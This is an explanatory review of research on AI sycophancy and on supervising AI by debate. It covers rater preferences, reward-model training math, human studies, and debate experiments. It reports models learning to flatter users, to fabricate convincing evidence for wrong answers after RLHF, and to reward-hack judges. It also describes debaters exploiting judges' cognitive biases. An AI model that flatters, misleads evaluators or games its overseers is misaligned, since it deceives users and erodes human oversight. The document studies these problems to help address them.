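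Participants became more certain, trusted the flattering AI more, rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, and were more willing to use it again. This suggests that they did not recognise the flattery and discount it, because then they should not have become more certain and would probably have trusted the AI less. They may still have noticed the flattery, since a person can know that a friend is being kind and still find the kindness persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how impartial they thought the AI was and compare their answers with how it behaved.

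Flattery is hard to spot in a single conversation. A supportive reply can read the same whether the user is in the right or in the wrong, and users can seldom look up the answer to a personal dispute. Participants also saw only one kind of AI, so they had nothing to compare it with.

An AI can also flatter users by disagreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says she thinks she did something wrong, and an AI that tells her she did what was right for her. The AI contradicts her stated view but tells her what she hopes to hear. The flattering AI in their experiments was also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's perspective, so users got less of the information that might have made them doubt their own accounts.

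Professionals can bias a model's advice toward their own opinion by including that opinion in the prompt. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician's mistaken first diagnosis steers the model toward the same mistake, and the model's confident answer then seems to confirm the diagnosis.

One recent experiment seems to show that people prefer advisers who disagree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. Two advisers recommended the option the participant's values favoured, one for reasons based on those values and the other for different reasons. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. Participants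 chose the third adviser 40% of the time, compared with 31% and 29% for the other two.

But the researchers inferred each participant's preferred option from the questionnaire, and people's general values do not always predict their decisions. Suppose that participants favoured the predicted option in 60% of cases and always chose an adviser who recommended the option they favoured. The two advisers who recommended the predicted option would then each be chosen about 30% of the time, and the third would be chosen 40% of the time. The actual results were almost exactly these, so they are compatible with people choosing advisers who agree with them.

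It would also fit what happened when participants next chose among the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, without seeing what each would recommend. The third adviser lost its lead, and none was a clear favourite. Park and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Critical or Compliant?*, for the finding that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less.

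## How raters' preference for agreement enters a trained model

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a flattering AI's responses about 9% higher in quality. A model trained on ratings like these could learn to flatter. That depends on how much raters favour agreement when they compare two responses, and on how that preference affects the model during training.

### What raters' choices reward

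In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, including how truthful they were and how well they matched the user's stated or implied beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature affects raters' choices when the others stay the same. It predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

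Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, but no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points. If two responses differed only in whether they matched the user's beliefs, raters would therefore prefer the matching one at most about 56% of the time. Raters also favoured truthful responses. When a response endorses a false belief, its agreement with the user makes raters more likely to prefer it, but its falsehood makes them less likely to. The regression doesn't show which effect is larger for a particular claim.

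Many users are right, and a good response should then agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) accounts for this in three datasets by using an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it. In tests, the grader matched human judgments of inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

The three datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from people who enter their own prompts on a website and compare answers from two models. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four responses. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

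| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters had a modest overall preference for agreement, and almost none in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Raters also often favoured agreement where it was appropriate, as with valid factual claims. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple story that raters generally like flattery and so teach it to models.

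If most users in a dataset are right, raters will mostly be right to prefer agreement, but a reward model trained on their choices might learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

To test raters on false claims, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and had an AI write replies to a user who stated each one. One reply corrected the user and explained the mistake. Another agreed with the user, and the researchers used a reward model to pick a convincing version from 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers compared each pair of replies without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that an AI model had rated as more likely to be true.

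The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model released in 2023, also usually scored the explained correction higher. But on the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing reply scored higher 95% of the time. The agreeing replies were also more detailed than the unexplained corrections, so the extra detail may account for some of their higher scores.

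The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and the researchers did not record what the crowdworkers believed. Some may have shared a misconception and liked the reply that agreed with it. Others may have had no opinion and found the reply well argued.

### What raters miss about their own choices

Raters may also have only a weak preference between two responses. In an experiment published in 2005 by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues, people chose between pairs of faces and then explained their choices. On some trials, the researchers secretly switched the faces before the explanation. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and otherwise gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. Researchers call this choice blindness. In a later study of moral opinions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

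Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people rating AI responses would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs. On four of each participant's trials, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed.

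One participant, asked to choose between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one about the planet Venus. The participant then saw the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet, in its place and praised it for being "specific and accurate". But people who missed a swap did not always come to prefer the substitute. AI raters sorted the justifications, and Wu had the results checked by hand. The reasons fitted the original choice in 69 cases and the substitute in 42, and were too vague to tell in 71.

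Missing a swap differs from missing an error in an output people agree with, because participants could have caught the swap by remembering what they had just chosen, without judging whether anything was true. The text they failed to question was also the one they had just rejected, and they apparently accepted it because they believed they had chosen it. The reverse happened in the 2016 experiment by Trouche, Mercier and colleagues, in which people rejected their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them.

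The swap also came after the participant had chosen, and in ordinary preference rating the original choice would already have been recorded. Wu's experiment therefore doesn't show that choice blindness puts wrong choices into training data. It does suggest that many choices are not firmly held. Participants' choices matched the existing dataset's only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

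Weak preferences do less harm if they vary at random, because random errors tend to cancel out. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that these preferences do not vary entirely at random. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

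In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped the "preferred" and "rejected" labels in a share of HH-RLHF's response pairs, then trained reward models on the data. The table shows how much the swaps reduced a small reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in test pairs with the original labels.

| Share of training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
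| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Accuracy barely changed until a large share of the labels was wrong, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much sooner. Wu had to swap about 16% of the labels to halve the gap for the small model and 33% for a larger one.

A simple calculation explains most of the difference. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If 30% of the labels are swapped at random, A wins 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). The reward model should still score A, the right response, higher. But the score gap that best fits the choices falls from 1.39 to 0.49, because the Bradley-Terry gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to B's.

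A preference for agreement is more dangerous than random labeling errors because it shifts labels in one direction. Suppose raters would choose a correction over an agreeing response 55% of the time. If a tenth of the labels are swapped at random, the correction still wins 54% of the time. If a preference for agreement instead moves a tenth of all labels from the correction to the agreeing response, the correction wins only 45% of the time and gets the lower score.

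An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss a reward model's learned preference for agreement. If the raters who label the test pairs share this preference with those who label the training pairs, a reward model that copies it will appear more accurate. Wu kept the original labels in the test pairs, so that test could detect some of the damage.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when a preference for agreement makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user's prompt contains a false belief, and some of the model's possible responses endorse it while others correct it. A rater's choice is evidence of a preference between agreement and correction only when the pair contains one response of each kind. If both responses endorse the belief, or both correct it, the choice shows only which of the two the rater prefers.

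For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues calculate the score gap that would explain how likely raters are to prefer the agreeing response. They then average these gaps. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing responses get a higher average reward exactly when the average gap is positive.

The next step is to train the language model to earn more reward without drifting too far from the original. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to:

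original probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training. At β = 0 the model doesn't change, and as β grows, it produces high-scoring responses more often.

Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correction. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters then prefer the agreeing response in 62% of pairs that contain one of each. Suppose also that the original model agrees with the user's mistake 40% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Training multiplies these odds by e^(0.5 × β), so at β = 2 they rise to 1.81, which is an agreement rate of 64%.

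| Strength of training (β) | Starts at 40%, raters favour agreement | Starts at 40%, raters favour correction | Starts at 2%, raters favour agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 1 | 52% | 29% | 3% |
| 2 | 64% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 83% | 8% | 13% |

At β = 4, the first model endorses the mistake 83% of the time, although raters preferred agreement in only 62% of mixed pairs. Even a six-point effect, the most that Sharma and colleagues estimated for a single feature, would raise agreement from 40% to 64% at this strength. This assumes the two responses are otherwise equal, but a response that endorses a mistake also loses credit for being untrue.

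The same process reduces sycophancy if raters favour corrections. The size of the rise also depends on the starting rate. The model that starts at 2% reaches 13%, a much smaller rise in percentage points, because it seldom agrees to begin with.

Real responses don't all get the same score, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad they win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall, but its average score is about 0.09 below that of corrections, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the bad responses very low scores. Very light training, with β below about 0.1, would slightly reduce agreement. Stronger training would increase it, because the trained model would stop giving the bad responses and give more of the decent agreeing ones.

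Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using prompts that Sharma and colleagues had designed to test sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, Shapira's team had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with three public reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

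Correction scored higher on most prompts, but far from all of them. Some of the difference may come from style, because the instructions to agree could have produced more encouraging or assertive text. The reward models were also small, with at most about seven billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

The researchers then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is not very surprising, because they used the same reward model to measure the preference and pick the responses. But it shows that a gap measured on responses written to order also predicts what happens with ordinary ones.

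Sharma and colleagues had also found mixed effects with the Claude 2 reward model. In one test, a user attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet, and the model may repeat the mistake. It did so less often when the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 32 responses. Over the course of reinforcement learning, however, it repeated the mistake more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments that the user liked or disliked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences at that stage cannot have been the only cause.

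Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how rewarding agreement in training affects a model in a more controlled way, although their rewards came from an AI judge. They trained a small Llama model repeatedly, each time telling the judge to reward a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, or else its opposite. Another AI wrote the judge's instructions. The researchers did not mention sycophancy to that AI, but some of the instructions it wrote still rewarded sycophancy. The social harmony instructions, for instance, favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong.

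After ten training steps, models trained toward the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained toward the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%). Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts this growth, but the gap was still small, even though the researchers had chosen 20 values likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

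Shapira and colleagues also derived a way to stop the increase. Developers would subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀)

M₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the original model's agreeing responses, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the invented example with the constant gap, M₁/M₀ is e^(0.5 × β), so the penalty is 0.5 at any strength of training. This penalty exactly cancels the raters' preference and leaves agreement at 40%.

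Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing the increase, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. Developers would also need to know which users are wrong, which is hard when the raters can't tell. They would need a reliable way to detect agreement too, because the model would learn any subtle forms the detector missed. The researchers did not test their penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a system chose among several responses.

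### Training that makes errors harder to catch

A model can also earn approval by making its mistakes more convincing, even to people who have no opinion on the question. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Thirty-five people then judged whether the story answers were correct, with three minutes for each question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them on their own test cases.

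| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The increases in the first and last rows are 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, so the catch rate in the programming task fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. The models' accuracy hardly improved.

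People tried at least as hard to find errors after the model was trained, but they missed more of them. They used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer on those written by the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The errors had become harder to find, which is a different problem from selective scrutiny. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote, and on story questions it made up more convincing evidence for its wrong answers.

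Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that faults in the training setup caused much of this effect. According to their post on ICLR Blogposts, the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model received none of the story. The model being trained could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model could not identify it, so training could mainly teach the model to sound right.

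They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human-judge part of the study or retrain the models in the other two settings. Their criticism casts little doubt on the finding that Wen and colleagues' judges approved more wrong answers from the trained models, but it makes the size of the effect a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The original experiment is more informative about what can happen when whoever provides the reward cannot check the answer. Human raters are sometimes in that position, for example when they have no time to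 read a long source.

### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer a response that agrees with a user's mistake. Raters may find the response kinder or more supportive, even if they know that the user is wrong. Or they may share the mistake, in which case the response agrees with them too. If the second reason matters much, the preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

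An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that 30% of people believe a certain myth. Given one response that agrees with the myth and one that doesn't, believers choose the agreeing response 80% of the time and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If users who state the myth rate the responses themselves, they choose the agreeing response in 80% of pairs. Random strangers would choose it in only 45% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30%). Suppose also that a model agrees with the myth 40% of the time before training, and that all agreeing responses get one score and all others get another. Training at β = 1 would raise the model's agreement to 73% with the users' ratings, but lower it to 35% with the strangers'.

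Independent raters help less when a misconception is widespread. If 60% of people believe it, they still prefer the agreeing response in 60% of pairs, and training raises the model's agreement to 50%. Independent raters therefore protect mainly against unusual mistakes. They also don't prevent raters who know the user is wrong from choosing the more supportive response.

Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. It would fit the results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts and strongly prefer agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. But across all claims, the preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, and the datasets also differ in their instructions, the models they compare and the kinds of claims users make. A better test would first record what each rater believes about the claim, then ask prompt writers and strangers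 to rate the same pairs of responses.

### Sycophancy in released models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to short-term signals of what people preferred. Chandna and colleagues are sceptical of the experiment by Wen and colleagues, but they accept that training on user feedback has already encouraged deployed systems to mislead people. They stress that user feedback is different from feedback from paid annotators. Users rate answers to their own questions, so these cases are compatible with the conjecture, but they are weak evidence for it because nobody trained a matching model on the ratings of independent people.

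Later models vary widely in how often they agree with claims they should question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit such agreement, and the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Developers can evidently get sycophancy close to zero on a test like this. But the messages were deliberately difficult and came from invented users, so the rates do not measure how often each model is sycophantic in everyday use.

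The models were most sycophantic toward people who seemed least willing to hear disagreement. On average, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled little openness to other views, and 14.0% of messages from very open users. Raters' preference for agreeable responses was also stronger in conversations with less open users.

Inappropriate agreement also rose, by an average of 6.97 percentage points, when the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were apparently responding to what they learned about the user. An assistant that remembers its user may therefore repeat more of that person's mistakes. Its agreement would then be weaker evidence that an answer is right, as with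 the AI that echoed its reviewer's answers.

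## Whether an opposing AI makes judges check what they already believe

An AI that echoes its user gives the user no reason to recheck a shared mistake, but a second AI could. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019) explain in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that the proposal is for problems where people struggle to judge the quality of an AI's solution. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. In training, the winner earns the reward, so each AI should learn to expose the faults in the other's case.

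### How an opponent could expose a congenial error

Suppose a judge believes the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains. One AI defends the myth, and she would probably accept what it says without checking. The other AI is rewarded only if she changes her mind, so training pushes it to present the strongest evidence against the myth, such as the fact that a stroke in almost any part of the brain can do harm. The judge doesn't have to become suspicious on her own, because the opposing AI warns her. In Levine's truth-default theory, a third party's warning is one of the few triggers for suspicion that still work when a false claim fits the listener's beliefs.

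The proposal assumes that false claims are harder to defend than to refute. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the judge must also be able to recognise a flaw when it is exposed. Irving and Amanda Askell gave a similar warning in a 2019 paper arguing that AI safety needs social scientists. They wanted researchers to test debate on people, because whether it works depends on how people judge arguments.

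An opposing AI can make sure that a judge sees an objection to her belief, but it can't make her treat the objection fairly. Edwards and Smith found that people think of far more objections to arguments against their own view than to arguments for it. If a judge does the same in a debate and believes the false answer, she will look harder for flaws in the correct case than in the wrong one.

### Debates about COVID-19 claims

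Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 debates, with judges from the same pool of people with mainstream or sceptical views as in their single-adviser sessions. After the judge gave a first answer, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could question either copy before answering again. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before one adviser | After one adviser |
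|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After a debate, judges were right about ten percentage points more often than after talking to one adviser. The advantage was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2), and 2.7 points of that gap existed from the start. The difference between the two groups of judges may also be partly chance, because a test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

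In the published version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change. Across the two subjects, debate beat a single adviser by 4 to 10 points.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Most people had opinions about COVID-19 by the time of that study. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead chose ten topics in science and technology that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. They analysed 507 human responses. Each person saw only one debate or talked to one adviser.

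Participants first gave their general belief about a topic, then chose between two specific statements. For example, someone who believes that nobody has ever built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound would be inclined to think that the American government only funded research into supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In fact, it banned them. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again.

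Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among the 92 people in the debate group, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead. However, the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. It finished about nine points higher than the other group, but with so few people that gap could easily be chance.

The 45 people in the debate group who began with the wrong general belief are the most relevant here. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, with 13 moving from the wrong statement to the right one and two moving the other way. Carro and colleagues report this change as not significant (p = 0.163), but only after a strict adjustment for the many comparisons they made. If this had been their only comparison, the result would be fairly convincing (p of about 0.007).

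Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. If a debate about the ban had persuaded someone that supersonic airliners existed, she should also have done better on a question about the crash of one in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4% on the new questions, compared with 50.6% on the original ones before the debate. The improvement was too small to rule out guessing, so it is unclear whether debates changed people's underlying beliefs or only their views of the statement being debated.

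### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Overall accuracy combines the wrong answers that judges correct with the right answers that they abandon. Debate would reduce errors that fit what judges already believe only by increasing the corrections. The table shows the two separately, using counts calculated from the percentages in both studies.

| Study and method | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
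|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 46% (79 of 173) | 31% (85 of 275) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 45% (74 of 165) | 15% (43 of 283) |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than a single adviser did in either study. Its advantage came from judges giving up fewer right answers, presumably because one of the two AIs always defended the right answer.

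The comparison is a hard test for debate, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that an opponent exposes congenial errors. The single advisers argued for a randomly assigned side, so about half of them attacked the judge's mistake, which an AI that echoes its user would rarely do. When the adviser supported the judge's mistake in the COVID-19 study, only 19% of judges corrected it, compared with 45% in debates. Judges abandoned only slightly more of their right answers in debates (15%) than when an adviser agreed with them (10%).

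If we treat a judge's first answer as the output under review, judges had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.90 in debates and 0.38 with an agreeing adviser. Their threshold (c) for dropping that answer was 0.58 in debates and 1.07 with an agreeing adviser. The gap in sensitivity is about twice its standard error, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same judges took part in many sessions. Still, the gap suggests that debates made judges better at telling their mistakes from their correct answers, as well as more willing to drop their answers in general.

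Judges still kept more than half of their wrong answers in both studies. In the COVID-19 debates, they corrected only a third of the wrong answers they had been most confident in (at least 70 out of 100). With one adviser, they corrected 42%, but the difference was not significant. Judges with mainstream views who kept a wrong answer became 9.9 points more confident in it after a debate and 20.0 points more confident after hearing from one adviser.

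### When one side argues more persuasively

The AIs in these experiments followed instructions to argue a side, and nobody had trained them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested what might happen if they did. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed. In 64 of the debates, the researchers had one side use a style designed to exploit a known bias:

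- anchoring, which plays on the pull of information the judge met early
- verbosity, or saying more than the argument needs
- professional-sounding jargon
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options

In the study, 369 participants each read one debate and named the culprit. These styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward whichever side used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges toward the manipulated side and moved none away.

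About 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used such a style. These participants had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the style may have helped them resist it. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more inclined to suspect the side they had already rejected.

On average, people did barely better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the truthful AI spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the truthful AI went first may just have been easier.

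Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. This is the most important omission for errors that fit what a judge already believes, since a debater can appeal to a belief without having to create it. An AI with information about a judge's beliefs could present a falsehood as a natural consequence of them. Neither Rahman's team nor Carro's told the debaters what the human judges believed.

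Rahman and colleagues tried this with simulated judges, AI models playing people with particular backgrounds and views on COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters had the judges' profiles and 77.3% when they did not, so there is no sign that the debaters exploited the judges' beliefs. This is only mildly reassuring, because debaters trained to win might use the same information more effectively, and a model playing a sceptic may not share a real sceptic's weaknesses.

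### Why predictable errors are worse than random ones

Debate can cope with judges who make occasional random slips. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of the small points on which debates turn, and her errors are random. Nine such judges, voting independently, would reach the right majority verdict 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that all the judges are wrong about the same tenth of the points. Adding more of them changes nothing, and a dishonest debater can steer the argument toward a point they get wrong. If it can choose among 20 unrelated points, the chance that at least one is among those is:

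1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A judge who is right about nine points in ten could therefore lose most debates to an AI that knew where she was weak.

People who share a belief tend to make the same mistakes, so false claims that fit the belief produce predictable errors. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. In a second paper from 2026, which Carro and colleagues summarise, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors, a tactic they call judge hacking.

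In 2025, Marie Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case for debate, a structured argument that an AI system trained through debate would be safe. The forum post *Can we trust the judge* describes one of their suggestions: hold one AI fixed and train its opponent to find flaws that a human judge might miss. This should expose more flaws, but it would not help with a judge who sees a flaw and dismisses it because she likes the conclusion.

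Another approach is to design the debate to tolerate some human errors. Suppose people are wrong about at most 5% of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The rules could let the critic overrule the human answer on any 5% of questions it chooses. An AI defending a claim could then win only with an argument that holds no matter where the human errors are.

The difficulty is that the 5% depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 5% of the questions they ordinarily face, but about most of the questions that trained debaters steer them toward. A belief that rarely matters in daily life could decide every debate on its subject. The rule also has a drawback, because some true claims depend on only a few human answers, all of which the critic could overrule.

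### Juries and AI judges

Several judges can correct each other's mistakes if they don't all make the same ones. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority verdict was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the 65.3% was the highest final accuracy in any of their experiments with people.

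A group's accuracy depended on what its members believed at the start. With weighted votes, groups were right 86.1% of the time after the debate if most members had started with the correct general belief, and 44.4% of the time if most had started with the wrong one. Voting tends to magnify such differences, so a group of people who share a misconception can do worse than one of its members. For example, the majority of three independent judges is right 65% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

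Discussion didn't solve this. In another experiment, 127 people read debates and then talked them over in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did, and some lost accuracy. Of the larger models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigning them a belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

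The researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret as bias because the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that stuck to a false belief may have been following the first instruction.

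Enlarging the panels of AI judges from three to seven brought no reliable improvement, probably because AI judges make similar mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of judges in panels of Qwen3 models on one benchmark. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent judges as n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), so seven judges with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent judges. Combining models from different families did not make their errors independent. Variety may still help a little, since in Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven with varied models and personas rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussing a debate, while panels made up of one model did not improve.

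### Training AIs to debate

The 2018 proposal was about training, so an opponent that only follows a prompt is a weak test of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model through debates about mathematics, with a weaker AI as the judge. The model played both solver and critic. As the solver, it answered a problem and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted the answer. As the critic, it attacked the solution and earned more reward the more often the judge rejected it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

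A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. The judge also remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones when there was a critic, but got steadily worse without one.

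This suggests that an opponent can protect a judge whose mistakes a model would otherwise learn to exploit during training. It is less clear that an opponent would protect a person who wants to believe the answer, because the AI judge's weaknesses probably had little to do with whether it agreed with the answer.

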